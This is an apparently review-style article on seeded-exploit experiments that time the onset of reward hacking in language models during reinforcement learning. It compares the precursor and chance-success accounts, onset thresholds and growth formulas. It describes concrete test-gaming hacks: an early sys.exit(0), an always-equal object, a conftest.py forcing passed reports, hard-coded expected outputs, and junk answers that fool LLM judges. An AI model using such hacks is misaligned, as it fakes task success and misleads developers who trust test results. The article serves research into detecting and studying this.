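# Seeded-exploit experiments and the timing of reward hacking in language-model reinforcement learning

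## What a seeded-exploit experiment is and what it is meant to find out

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning model earns high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without doing the intended task. Suppose a language model has to write a Python function that sorts a list. An automatic evaluator runs the model's file together with assertions, which compare the function's output with the right answer and stop the program with an error if the two differ. The evaluator checks only the program's exit code, which by convention is 0 when nothing went wrong. The model can pass without sorting the list by writing `sys.exit(0)` near the top of its file, which ends the program with code 0 before any assertion runs.

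In a seeded-exploit experiment, researchers tell a model about a hack of this sort or show it one, train the model by reinforcement learning where the hack is rewarded, and examine it at short intervals to find when it starts to cheat. An unseeded exploit is one that nobody taught the model, so it has to come from the model's own sampling or from ordinary pretraining knowledge. Researchers mainly want to learn whether anything measurable changes inside the model before the cheating shows. Most of the work dates from 2025 and 2026 and uses fairly small open models that write code.

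### Reinforcement learning on coding tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make well-graded attempts more likely. Each sampled attempt is called a rollout. A rollout here is one program, usually with the reasoning the model wrote before it. The algorithm updates the parameters after each batch of rollouts, then repeats the process with the updated model. Each round is a training step, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at a particular step.

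Code suits this kind of training because a machine can grade a program by running it. But the grade is only a stand-in for what the developer wants, so experimenters keep two scores: the proxy reward, a flawed score that drives training, and the gold reward, a stricter score that measures the intended task. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on the fraction of tests passed in an incomplete suite with known loopholes, and kept a complete suite for measurement. They count a rollout as a hack if its proxy reward is at least 0.8 and its gold reward is below 0.1. The hack rate is the share of rollouts at a step that exploit the loophole, and the baseline rate is the hack rate before reinforcement learning starts.

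Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) credits to Shao and colleagues (2024). For each prompt the algorithm samples a group of rollouts and compares them with one another. The advantage of rollout $i$, with reward $r_i$, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. A positive advantage makes the text of that rollout more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. As *SVoT* (2026) sets out, the full objective also limits how far one update can move a probability and penalises drift away from a reference model.

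If seven of eight rollouts on a hard problem are honest attempts that fail and score 0, and the eighth is a hack that scores 1, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The hack then gets an advantage of roughly +2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so a single success pushes the model strongly towards the hack. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, however close one rollout came to the hack. The advantages are also zero if all eight pass, some honestly and some by cheating, because the proxy reward gives both kinds of pass the same score. With pass-or-fail scoring, then, training reinforces a hack only when some rollouts in a group use it and others fail.

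### The design in order

Experimenters begin by choosing exploits that a program can detect without judgement calls. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the UK AI Security Institute's reproduction of a November 2025 Anthropic study, lists three from that study: an early call to `sys.exit(0)`; an object, often called AlwaysEqual, whose equality method always returns "true"; and a `conftest.py` file that changes the test report's outcome to "passed". In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) made detection even easier by altering the test cases of 103 coding problems so that the expected answers are wrong. An honest solution fails such tests, so a pass is strong evidence of a hack.

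Researchers next teach the model about the exploits. The simplest way is to describe them in the system prompt, the instructions that precede every task. The other common way is synthetic-document fine-tuning (SDF), in which researchers have a language model write thousands of invented articles, posts and papers that state the chosen facts, and then continue training the subject model on that text. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses both methods. It treats the synthetic documents as a stand-in for material about the test environment that could end up in a developer's training corpus by accident, where the model would learn it long before reinforcement learning.

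Jose and Stastny's corpus holds about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens (word fragments). Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the ideas and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the text. One document is a magazine-style essay that opens with a real case from 2016, in which an OpenAI agent drove a boat in circles to collect bonus points instead of racing. The researchers mixed the corpus half and half with ordinary pretraining text and trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the mixture for one pass. Earlier work they cite found that a model trained this way behaves as if it believed the implanted claim, even if the claim is false, and often keeps doing so under adversarial prompting.

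Fine-tuning on documents can also change a model's behaviour before any reinforcement learning. In an earlier study on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic compared a pro-hacking corpus of 149.9 million tokens with an anti-hacking one of 92.3 million, and most of the change in the rate of reward hacking came within the first 64 steps of fine-tuning. To get a usable baseline rate, an experimenter therefore has to measure it after fine-tuning on the documents, not on the original model.

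The model then undergoes reinforcement learning in an environment that leaves the loophole open. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy* trains four open models for 500 GRPO steps on 1,461 programming problems. A leaky evaluator supplies the main part of the reward, and a strict one audits the results without influencing training. Jose and Stastny's standard run lasts only 24 steps.

How often to save a checkpoint depends on how fast the behaviour changes, which nobody knows beforehand. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a set of small experiments by Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted training, the planted behaviour rose from near zero to about half of all rollouts in roughly 20 steps. Checkpoints 50 steps apart could have missed the whole rise. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the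 rise is slow enough that the paper gives the onset as an interval as well as a single step.

At each checkpoint the experimenters measure behaviour, mostly the hack rate, and in some studies they also measure internal state. Beigi and colleagues measure internal state in three ways. First, a second language model reads the reasoning in each rollout and grades it for signs that the subject model is thinking about the evaluator. Second, the researchers show every checkpoint the same set of solutions and ask whether each one is correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Third, they record the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, just before it answers those questions, and look for directions in them that correspond to the answers. Because the solutions stay the same, any change in the scores comes from the model and not from a change in what it wrote.

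The last element is a control run, in which the same model trains on the same problems with the loophole closed. Jose and Stastny used a patched version of their environment as the control. Reinforcement learning changes a model in many ways unrelated to cheating, such as making it better at the tasks and more used to their format, so a signal that rises just as fast in the patched environment does not indicate that hacking is coming. If the model was seeded with documents, the control needs the same documents, because a corpus about test loopholes could by itself produce activations that look like thinking about loopholes.

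### Why plant the exploit at all

An alternative to seeding an exploit is to leave a loophole open and wait for the model to find it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried this in *Investigating reward hacking*, using about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The problem descriptions contained hints from which a model could in principle work out the exploit. The group trained mainly the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models, and varied the number of turns, the mix of exploits and the training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all. In one example run, the gap between the weak and secure verifiers' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine but buggy attempts that passed the weak tests. Models hacked at high rates only when the prompt asked them to, which the group considered too unlike real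 training to be useful.

Waiting for an unseeded hack can also take a lot of computing. A run that never produces a hack uses as much computing as one that does, but researchers learn nothing from it about how hacking starts. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, spent about 9,000 GPU hours on 325 runs, with models of only 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The wait depends heavily on the model and the hack, and it can be short. Prime Intellect planted a loophole without telling its one-billion-parameter model about it, and the model exploited it within 100 steps, for less than a dollar.

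The other difficulty, which more money would not solve, is that nobody can write a detector for a hack they have not thought of. A researcher needs to know which exploit to look for before measuring its baseline rate or finding an activation pattern that goes with it. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* notes that its own method of estimating rare hacks could give a precise estimate for one class and still overlook another class with a higher probability. Seeding removes this problem because the researcher chooses the exploit in advance. It also makes the starting point somewhat artificial, since the model begins with knowledge that an ordinary training run might never have given it.

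### Two accounts of how hacking begins

The precursor hypothesis is that hacking develops from earlier changes in the model. On this view, training against a flawed score gradually teaches the model what the evaluator does and does not check, and the model starts to cheat once it has learned enough. A precursor is a measurable change of this kind that comes before the onset of hacking and predicts it. Beigi and colleagues give the fullest statement of this view. They report that their models became better at judging whether a solution is correct, then at predicting what the tests would accept, and then at reasoning about exploits, all before hacking became frequent. Their models saw only the problem statements, so the claim does not depend on implanted knowledge.

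The chance-success hypothesis requires no such build-up. A model with a small probability of producing the hack will eventually sample it. The hack scores higher than the failed attempts in its group, so the next update makes it more likely. Prime Intellect's measurements fit this hypothesis. While the rate of the planted behaviour was near zero, the hidden reward hardly varied within a group, so GRPO had little to amplify. The variation rose with the behaviour and peaked within two steps of takeoff. Deng and colleagues also describe rare hacks that the model discovers through sampling and training then amplifies. They found that more rollouts per prompt can make takeoff happen earlier, as expected if discovery depends partly on luck. But they also found that a model with a higher baseline rate sometimes took longer to reach takeoff, so luck and starting frequency cannot fully explain the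 timing.

Closely spaced checkpoints should look different under the two hypotheses. If there is a precursor, some internal measure should rise while the hack rate is still flat, and rise earlier in runs that hack earlier. When the loophole is closed, the measure should stay flat or rise less. Two checkpoints with the same low hack rate but different internal scores should differ in how they later hack. If chance success fully explains the onset of hacking, internal measures should stay flat until the first rewarded hack and then move with the hack rate. Repeated runs from the same starting model should begin to hack at scattered times, and nothing measured in the model beforehand, apart from the baseline hack rate, should predict which run will hack first.

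Separating the two is harder than it sounds because studies date onset by a threshold rather than by the first hack. Deng and colleagues date it to when half of all rollouts contain hacks. Their runs averaged roughly 250 rollouts per step, so even a hack rate of 1 percent means two or three hacks per step, long before the threshold. An internal signal that rises during that stretch precedes onset and may well be useful as a warning, but the early successes could have caused it. Only a signal that rises before the first rewarded hack counts clearly against the chance-success account.

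The evidence on early hacks is also mixed. In *reward hacking indicators*, EleutherAI followed a model through supervised fine-tuning on exploits (imitation of examples, with no reward involved) and searched its reasoning for words such as "exploit" or "cheat". The reasoning behind most early exploits contained no such words, and ordinary problem-solving had led to code that beat the checker. Later exploits looked deliberate. Yet the estimated probability of deliberate exploits was rising from early on, and its trend predicted which exploit types would become common. The first hacks may therefore be accidental even as deliberate ones become more likely. This experiment could not show whether reinforcement learning produces the same pattern.

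### Knowing an exploit, being disposed to use it, having used it

A model knows an exploit if it can describe it or carry it out on request. It is disposed to use the exploit if it does so unasked on a task that allows it. It has practised the exploit if it has used it in training and received reward for doing so. EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiments in *Investigating reward hacking* show that models with similar knowledge can differ in disposition. After training on 13 types of exploit, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent of 13 new types when the prompt asked them to look, so a test of knowledge alone would have rated them as equally risky. Without the request, GPT-OSS still exploited in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent.

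Seeding is meant to supply knowledge and leave disposition and practice to the training run. If the model can already describe `sys.exit(0)` at step 0, a change at step 50 can't be explained by the model discovering that the trick exists. Under the precursor hypothesis, disposition, or the reasoning that feeds it, then shifts before practice begins, while under the chance-success hypothesis, practice creates the disposition. Real seeds don't separate knowledge from disposition this cleanly. Jose and Stastny's documents describe the hacks and also present them as acceptable, and the researchers cite both the facts and the favourable framing as reasons their model took up hacking sooner.

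A model that practises one exploit can also start using others. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), three Qwen models learned to override the program that checked their answers in a number puzzle. On HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, they cheated differently, writing the expected outputs of the visible tests directly into their code. Between 5 and 40 percent of the solutions that passed the visible tests showed this behaviour, and the rates rose both after fine-tuning on examples and after reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* interprets this as a sign that the models had acquired a general disposition to exploit proxy rewards. The rates differed widely between models given identical training, which suggests that much also depends on what each model was like beforehand.

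## How onset is defined and what simple theory predicts

Onset is the first training step at which the hack rate meets a threshold, and most studies set their own threshold. One of the newest rules comes from *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026). The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with another language model judging the answers. Language-model judges sometimes accept worthless responses, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:", and the researchers recorded when the trained model began to exploit this. The table compares their rule with five others.

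| Study | What it counts | Rule for onset |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Hacks among the training rollouts at a step | First step with at least half |
| Prime Intellect | Responses that contain a secretly rewarded word | First step at 50% |
| Beigi and colleagues | Rollouts that pass the proxy tests and fail the gold tests | First of two evaluations in a row at 25% or more |
| EleutherAI | Successful exploits of one type | No date; asks only whether the rate ever exceeds 10% |
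| *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Gap between biased and clean scores, and share of top-scoring responses with the shortcut | First step at which both meet their thresholds, for 12 pairs of thresholds |
| Lyu and colleagues | Wrong answers of one type that the judge accepts | First of two evaluations in a row at least 5 points above the starting rate |

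The choice of definition can move onset considerably within a single run. In Beigi and colleagues' main experiment, the hack rate reached 25 percent at about step 164 and was still about 40 percent at step 180, so a rule that defines onset as the point where half of rollouts hack would place it after step 180.

The best threshold depends on its purpose. Deng and colleagues want to know how long a developer can train before cheating dominates, so half of all rollouts is a natural threshold. A lower threshold gives earlier warning but also picks up noise. To handle this, Lyu and colleagues subtract the starting rate, because their judges make some mistakes from the beginning, and require the rise to last for two evaluations. Each evaluation covers 200 outputs, so a rise of 5 percentage points means ten more bad answers. EleutherAI says it chose its 10 percent threshold arbitrarily and explored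 no others.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides the clearest evidence of how much the threshold matters. Its judge has a known bias, for example towards responses that praise themselves, and adds a bonus of 0.5 to any response with the favoured feature. The paper tracks the score gap and the share of top-scoring responses that use the shortcut, averaging each over five neighbouring steps. It pairs three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the share (15, 20, 25 and 30 percent). Each response earns either the whole bonus or none of it, so the gap thresholds are equivalent to 16, 20 and 24 percent of all responses earning it. Each of the 12 pairs gives a candidate onset. The paper uses the most frequent candidate as the official onset, and the earliest and latest as the ends of an interval around it.

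Depending on the run, different thresholds gave onsets that spanned 4 to 142 steps. In one run with a bias towards certain words, every pair of thresholds put the onset between steps 91 and 95. In a run with a bias towards a three-part structure, the candidates ranged from step 301 to step 443, and the official onset was the earliest. An internal signal that appeared at step 350 of that run would precede onset under some thresholds and follow it under others. A claim that some signal leads hacking by 40 steps therefore needs checking against several thresholds, at least where the rise is gradual.

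Studies also differ in what they count as a hack. In Deng and colleagues' main environment, the model can write its own `run_tests()` function, which the evaluator runs. They count a rollout as a hack if that function is rigged, even when the attempt fails or the solution would have passed the honest tests. Beigi and colleagues count only solutions that fail the gold tests. A model that solves a problem and also tampers with the tests would therefore raise the hack rate under the first definition but not the second.

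### Runs that never reach the threshold

Some runs end before hacking takes off, and leaving them out makes hacking seem to start earlier than it does. Statisticians call these runs censored, because the onset, if there is one, comes after the last step. Deng and colleagues assign the last step of training as the onset, which keeps the run in the data but understates the time to onset. If more than half the runs of a recipe never hack, the median onset equals the length of training, so a forecast can have zero error even if no onset was observed. More than half the runs probably never hacked at the lowest learning rate in their main evaluation, where both their simulator and an estimate from real runs had an error of exactly zero, as they would if almost no run reached the threshold.

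Two of the eight combinations of dataset and bias in the study of biased judges were such cases, and its comparison of onset times covers only the other six. The paper suggests that the favoured behaviours were too rare in those two settings and that the model might have found them with many more steps. Prime Intellect records one of its runs as "> 100" because the planted behaviour was at 47.7 percent when training stopped at step 100.

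Of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems, 9 finished 300 steps without an onset. Lyu and colleagues therefore use a Cox model, the standard statistical method for such data, which estimates how likely onset is at each step given that it has not happened yet. A run without an onset counts as evidence only up to its last step.

### The detection floor

A model can have a true hack rate above zero and still produce no hacks in a sample. If it hacks with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no hack in $n$ independent rollouts is $(1-p)^n$. This chance is 5 percent when $p$ is about $3/n$, so the 95 percent upper bound on the true rate after $n$ rollouts without a hack is roughly $3/n$. The bound is 1.5 percent for an evaluation of 200 outputs and 1.2 percent for a training step of 256 rollouts, so a flat line at zero on a plot of such evaluations shows only that the rate was below about 1 percent.

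In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment, for example, four of the exploit types, covering 62 problems, produced no hits at the first three checkpoints. With 64 attempts per problem, each checkpoint had just under 4,000 attempts, which puts an upper bound of about 0.08 percent on the exploit rate. At the next checkpoint the measured rate was 0.1 percent. The exploits may have emerged between the third and fourth checkpoints, but the rate could also have been close to 0.08 percent all along. The bound is also too low, because attempts at the same problem are not independent. A hack can be common on one problem in a hundred and absent from the rest.

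A hack has many more chances to appear during training than in a single evaluation. The runs of Deng and colleagues averaged about 59,000 rollouts. A hack with a constant rate of 0.01 percent would appear about six times in such a run, while a check of 256 rollouts would miss it 97 percent of the time. Researchers who log every training rollout can detect lower rates by pooling neighbouring steps, but they then know less precisely when the rate changed.

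### Two formulas for the growth of a hack

Simple theory can predict how the hack rate might change below the floor. Suppose a single hack always earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. Let $h$ be the current hack rate and $p$ the baseline rate. The easiest quantity to follow is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{h}{1-h}$, which is 0 at a hack rate of 50 percent, about −4.6 at 1 percent and about −6.9 at 0.1 percent.

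The simplest assumption is that each training step adds the same amount $c$ to the log-odds. The number of steps needed to reach 50 percent is then

$$T = \frac{1}{c}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Under this steady-growth formula, the odds of hacking multiply by the same factor at every step. The baseline rate of hacking therefore has little effect on when it takes over. Raising the baseline from 0.1 percent to 1 percent lowers the logarithm from 6.9 to 4.6, so hacking takes over in about two-thirds of the time.

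GRPO gives a reason to expect something else, because the strength of its updates depends on how common the hack is. Treat the choice between hacking and not hacking as a single switch whose setting is the log-odds. The average push that one batch gives the switch equals $h(1-h)$ times the difference between the advantage of a hack and that of an honest failure. With raw rewards that difference is 1. GRPO, however, divides by the standard deviation of the group, which is $\sqrt{h(1-h)}$ for rewards of 0 and 1. The difference in advantage becomes $1/\sqrt{h(1-h)}$, and the average push becomes $\sqrt{h(1-h)}$. Since the hack rate itself changes by $h(1-h)$ per unit of log-odds,

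$$\frac{dh}{dt} = k\,[h(1-h)]^{3/2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad T = \frac{2}{k}\cdot\frac{1-2p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where $k$ stands for the learning rate and everything else that sets the pace. Under this square-root formula a rare hack waits much longer. Going from 0.1 percent to 1 percent cuts the fraction from 31.6 to 9.8, which makes the time 3.2 times shorter.

Even this calculation overstates how easily the model learns very rare hacks, because it assumes that every batch contains exactly its expected share of them. Real groups are small, and a group of $G$ rollouts contains at least one hack with probability $1-(1-p)^G$. At a baseline of 0.1 percent, that probability is 1.6 percent for $G=16$ and 6.2 percent for $G=64$. The remaining groups contain only failures, so the model learns nothing from them.

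When a group contains exactly one hack, that hack's advantage is large, $\sqrt{G-1}$, or about 3.9 in a group of 16. This only partly makes up for the groups with no hacks. Averaged over all groups, the push is about $p\sqrt{G-1}$ when $p$ is far below $1/G$. For a group of 16 and a baseline of 0.1 percent, that is about an eighth of what the square-root formula gives. Because the push is proportional to $p$ itself, a hack that is ten times rarer takes nearly ten times as long to emerge. Going from 16 to 64 rollouts per group roughly doubles the average push, which is consistent with Deng and colleagues' observation that more rollouts per prompt can make onset earlier.

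### Prime Intellect's hidden words

Prime Intellect's experiments offer a rough test. The company asked Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one particular word. It ran a separate experiment for each word, with 128 rollouts per step and 100 steps. The words ranged from ones that belong in such a story to ones that don't. ("Whisper" already appeared in 83.59 percent of stories, so it has no onset to predict.)

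The last two columns of the table are rough calculations from the published baselines. Prime Intellect did not make these predictions. The steady-growth formula uses the average pace from "forgotten" and "midnight", and the square-root formula uses the pace from "forgotten" alone.

| Word | Baseline rate | Observed step at 50% | Steady growth | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | used for fit | used for fit |
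| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | used for fit | 27 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 51 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 | 63 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | after 100 | 28 | 87 |

Steady growth fits the common words but not the rare ones. It implies that each doubling of the baseline brings onset about three steps earlier, and Prime Intellect reports three to five steps per doubling for baselines above roughly 1 percent. Below that, the company describes the relationship as flattening and says that an early "search" phase takes up most of the time. Flattening fits "ocean" and "copper", which took off almost together, but not "copper" and "Tuesday", where halving the baseline added at least 55 steps.

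The square-root formula fits better, but still not well. It predicts too slow an onset for the three words in the middle and too fast an onset for "Tuesday". The formula may not apply, because Prime Intellect describes the training signal only as better or worse than the group average and doesn't specify whether its software divides by the standard deviation.

The baselines are also imprecise. All of them are multiples of 1/640, as they would be if the company had counted words in five batches of 128 stories. In that case, "ocean" appeared three times, "copper" twice and "Tuesday" once. A single appearance in 640 stories is compatible with a true rate between about 0.004 and 0.9 percent. If the true rate for "Tuesday" was 0.12 percent instead of 0.16, the square-root formula would predict takeoff at about step 101, close to what happened. Sampling error can't reconcile steady growth with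 the results in the same way. To reach 50 percent only at step 101, "Tuesday" would have needed a baseline of about one in nine billion, and at that rate it should not have appeared in the sample.

"Tuesday" may also have been slow because the model had to change the kind of story it wrote to include a day of the week. Both formulas leave this out because they treat the hack as a single switch. As "Tuesday" became common, nine other words that Prime Intellect tracked shifted by more than 5 percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. The stories moved from fairy tale towards adventure. Training on "copper" had almost no such side effects, since a copper key fits easily into a forest story.

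Prime Intellect concludes that there is no rarity floor, meaning that rare hacks take longer to emerge but are still a risk. Its data support this for rates down to about 0.16 percent, but not for arbitrarily rare hacks, because training can only reinforce a hack after sampling it. At 128 rollouts per step, a hack with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in 7,800 steps, and many runs end long before that.

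### Counting rewards until takeoff

Lyu and colleagues tested a different rule, that a hack takes off after it has been rewarded a roughly fixed number of times. They define exposure as the expected number of rewarded hacks per step at the start of training. To calculate it, they multiply the rate at which the model produces a worthless pattern by the rate at which the judge accepts it and by the number of responses per step, here 256. If the rule holds, the onset step should be inversely proportional to exposure.

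The natural rates were far too low to test this, with only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model matching any of 14 known patterns. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with each pattern replacing 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of them, and then ran GRPO for 300 steps against seven judges. Of the 36 main runs, 12 had an onset, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure was the first to reach it. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first pattern in only six.

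The timing was also close to the prediction. On logarithmic axes, onset step against exposure had a slope of −1.03, where exact inverse proportionality would give −1. The number of rewards a pattern collected before onset was only roughly constant, ranging from 234 to 804. The researchers then recorded predictions for ten further runs before training. The predicted pattern won nine of these runs, and all nine onsets fell inside the predicted 90 percent windows. In the six runs that started with only two seeded patterns, however, onset came at 62 to 73 percent of the predicted step, so the fit from the main runs consistently predicted it too late.

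This result differs from the slope of about −0.5 that the square-root formula would give for rare hacks because the hack was not the only response that earned reward. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23 percent of all responses early in training, many of them honest correct answers. Those answers determine most of the spread of rewards within a group, so the standard deviation hardly depends on how common the hack is. Dividing by it therefore no longer amplifies the push toward rare hacks, and the push is proportional to their rate.

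All of these rules predict that a higher baseline rate leads to an earlier onset if everything else is equal. They therefore can't explain the finding by Deng and colleagues that a model with a higher baseline rate sometimes takes longer to reach takeoff. But models usually differ in other ways too, and one difference that clearly matters is how well they do on the honest task.

### How the honest task changes the timing

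In another set of experiments, Prime Intellect kept the rewarded word fixed and varied the difficulty of the visible task. The model had to write a short text about exercise that met constraints such as having no commas and exactly five sentences. The reward was a weighted average of the score for these constraints and a hidden bonus for the word "silver".

| Visible task | Visible score during training | Step at which "silver" reached 50% |
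|---|---|---|
| Must satisfy every constraint | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest constraint counts | At its maximum from the start | 47 |
| Must satisfy any one constraint | At its maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average over all constraints | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven constraints | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

Onset thus moved by a factor of two although the hack stayed the same. It came earliest when the visible task was impossible and latest when the model could still improve at it. When every response gets the same visible score, rewards differ only because of the hidden word, so the advantage depends entirely on it. The signal for the hidden word is weaker when visible scores also vary, because the advantage then depends on both.

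The company also tried forbidding the letter "v", which rules out "silver". This made hacking easier, because many ordinary words contain a "v" and the visible score soon stopped improving. Telling the model in the prompt not to write about metals or metallic colours also backfired, bringing takeoff forward from step 64 to step 41. With a prompt that allowed the model to optimise for any scoring pattern, takeoff came at step 51.

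On the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama, the ban again made onset earlier, moving it from step 66 to step 53, but with the permissive prompt the model did not hack within 100 steps. Differences of this size may be partly due to chance. When Deng and colleagues compared two sets of five runs with identical settings, the median onsets differed by about 24 percent on average.

Lyu and colleagues also found that hard problems promote hacking, but in their experiments easy ones prevented it. They compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems. In seven pairs a hack took off on the hard problems and not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. They explain this by the advantage that GRPO assigns to an accepted response. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share $q$, it is

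$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This was between 1.7 and 2.0 on the hard problems and between 0.7 and 0.8 on the easy ones. The mix of sources also differed between the hard and easy problems, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

The two studies get different results on easy tasks because their hacks earn reward in different ways. In Prime Intellect's setup, the hidden word earns a bonus on top of the visible score, so it increases the reward even when the model does the task perfectly. In the setup of Lyu and colleagues, the hack replaces an honest answer and can earn no more than an honest answer that passes, so the model gains little by switching if most of its honest answers already pass. Ending a program with `sys.exit(0)` is also a hack of this second kind, so coding experiments should resemble the maths runs more closely, and hacking should become common first on problems that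 the model can rarely solve.

### Why a sudden takeoff need not be sudden

Prime Intellect found that the hidden reward varied most within two steps of takeoff, when "silver" appeared in 34 to 58 percent of responses. This follows almost entirely from arithmetic. If the hack rate is $h$, a reward of 0 or 1 has variance $h(1-h)$, which is largest at $h=0.5$, and the company defines takeoff as when the rate crosses 50 percent. The peak confirms that GRPO pushes hardest around that point, but it can't serve as an early warning, because at a hack rate of 1 percent the variance is only 4 percent of its maximum.

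A hack that grows smoothly can still seem to appear suddenly. Suppose its baseline is 0.1 percent and a researcher checks 128 rollouts per step, which puts the detection floor at about 2.3 percent. Under the steady-growth formula, with the pace fitted to Prime Intellect's common words, the hack stays below the floor for 14 steps and reaches 50 percent 16 steps later. Under the square-root formula, it stays below the floor for 88 steps and reaches 50 percent 22 steps later. Although both formulas are smooth, each produces a plot with a flat line followed by a steep climb, much like the ramp of roughly 20 steps that Prime Intellect observed.

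A sharp bend in the curve is therefore poor evidence that the model discovered something at that moment. To show that an internal signal came before the first hacks, researchers would need far more rollouts from the early checkpoints than a training step provides. Even 3,000 rollouts with no hacks lower the upper bound on the hacking rate only to 0.1 percent.

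## Runs seeded with documents or prompts

If a higher baseline rate of hacking leads to earlier onset, telling a model about a hack should make it cheat sooner, but only if it raises that rate. A model can know about a hack without being more likely to try it. Experimenters have seeded models with neutral documents, documents that condemn the hacks, documents that approve of them, and prompts that forbid them, and in most cases hacking followed. It is much less clear how many steps earlier the seeding made hacking start, because few studies also ran the same training without it.

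### The Anthropic design

Most of these experiments copy a study that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They mainly wanted to know whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks also starts to misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They and most of the researchers who copied the design were less interested in the timing of the cheating.

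According to later papers, Anthropic started from a pretrained model, taught it three hacks (`sys.exit(0)`, the AlwaysEqual object and the `conftest.py` file) and then ran reinforcement learning in coding environments from its own production training. In one version, the system prompt described the hacks. In the other, the model learned about them from synthetic documents and then did a short warm-up on coding transcripts from an earlier production run. Anthropic tried several sets of synthetic documents and diluted them with ordinary pretraining text, in one case to 1 percent of the mix.

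Seeding was apparently necessary in practice. Yudelson and Ivanov report second-hand, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, that Anthropic had great difficulty getting Claude to find hacks by its own exploration. If this is right, an unseeded run would probably have ended before any hacking began, so it would have given only a lower limit on how much time seeding saved.

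### The UK reproduction

Anthropic's environments and Claude's weights are private, so outsiders can't rerun the study. The UK AI Security Institute rebuilt it from openly available components in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. It used two Olmo 3 models (7 and 32 billion parameters), whose developers publish checkpoints from every stage of training, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models (20 and 120 billion parameters).

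The institute generated about 70,000 synthetic documents that describe the three hacks without stressing or playing down any link between hacking and misalignment. Each model trained on them for two passes, about 150 million tokens in all, with no ordinary text mixed in. The Olmo models started from checkpoints that had not yet learned to follow instructions, while the GPT-OSS models started from OpenAI's finished releases. Instruction tuning came next, using 100,000 requests paired with good answers to teach basic formats before reinforcement learning.

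To make the coding problems hard, the institute filtered a set of competition problems until Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 percent of them. Hacking then became more consistent, especially in the more capable models. This fits the finding by Lyu and colleagues that a hack spreads more easily when honest answers rarely pass. A rollout earned one point for putting its reasoning in the right tags and four more if it also passed the tests.

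The institute used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for the reinforcement learning. Both algorithms limit how far one update can change the probability of a token relative to its old value. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.1 percent can rise only to about 0.12 percent, while one at 80 percent can rise to 96 percent. The limit therefore restricts rare behaviour the most. DAPO has separate upper and lower limits, so researchers can loosen the upper one on its own.

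To get models to hack when they had learned about the hacks only from documents, the institute had to raise the upper limit and sample more rollouts per problem than in the prompted runs. Both changes help a rare hack to spread, so a difference in onset between the document runs and the prompted runs would not show which kind of seed works faster.

### Knowledge came first and hacking only sometimes followed

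Before reinforcement learning, the seeded models had clearly learned about the hacks from the documents. When answering general questions about reward hacking, they mentioned the specific hacks 25 to 30 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 7 percent for the original models. But their behaviour on coding problems barely changed. When the prompt didn't describe the hacks, the seeded models used them extremely rarely and the original models never did. Even that small difference could matter, because training can only amplify a hack that a model sometimes uses.

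The institute then ran reinforcement learning twice for each model, again without mentioning hacks in the prompt. All four Olmo runs learned to hack, and none of the four GPT-OSS runs did. Two runs per model is few, but both runs had the same outcome for every model, which suggests that luck in sampling was not the main factor. If every run had an even chance of learning to hack, the two runs would match for all four models only one time in 16.

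When the prompt described the exploits and no documents were used, all four models, including GPT-OSS, learned to hack under most settings of the KL penalty (the term that discourages drift from the reference model), even though the prompt also told them not to. The institute also mistakenly ran a version with both the documents and the prompt, and all four models learned to hack in that version too.

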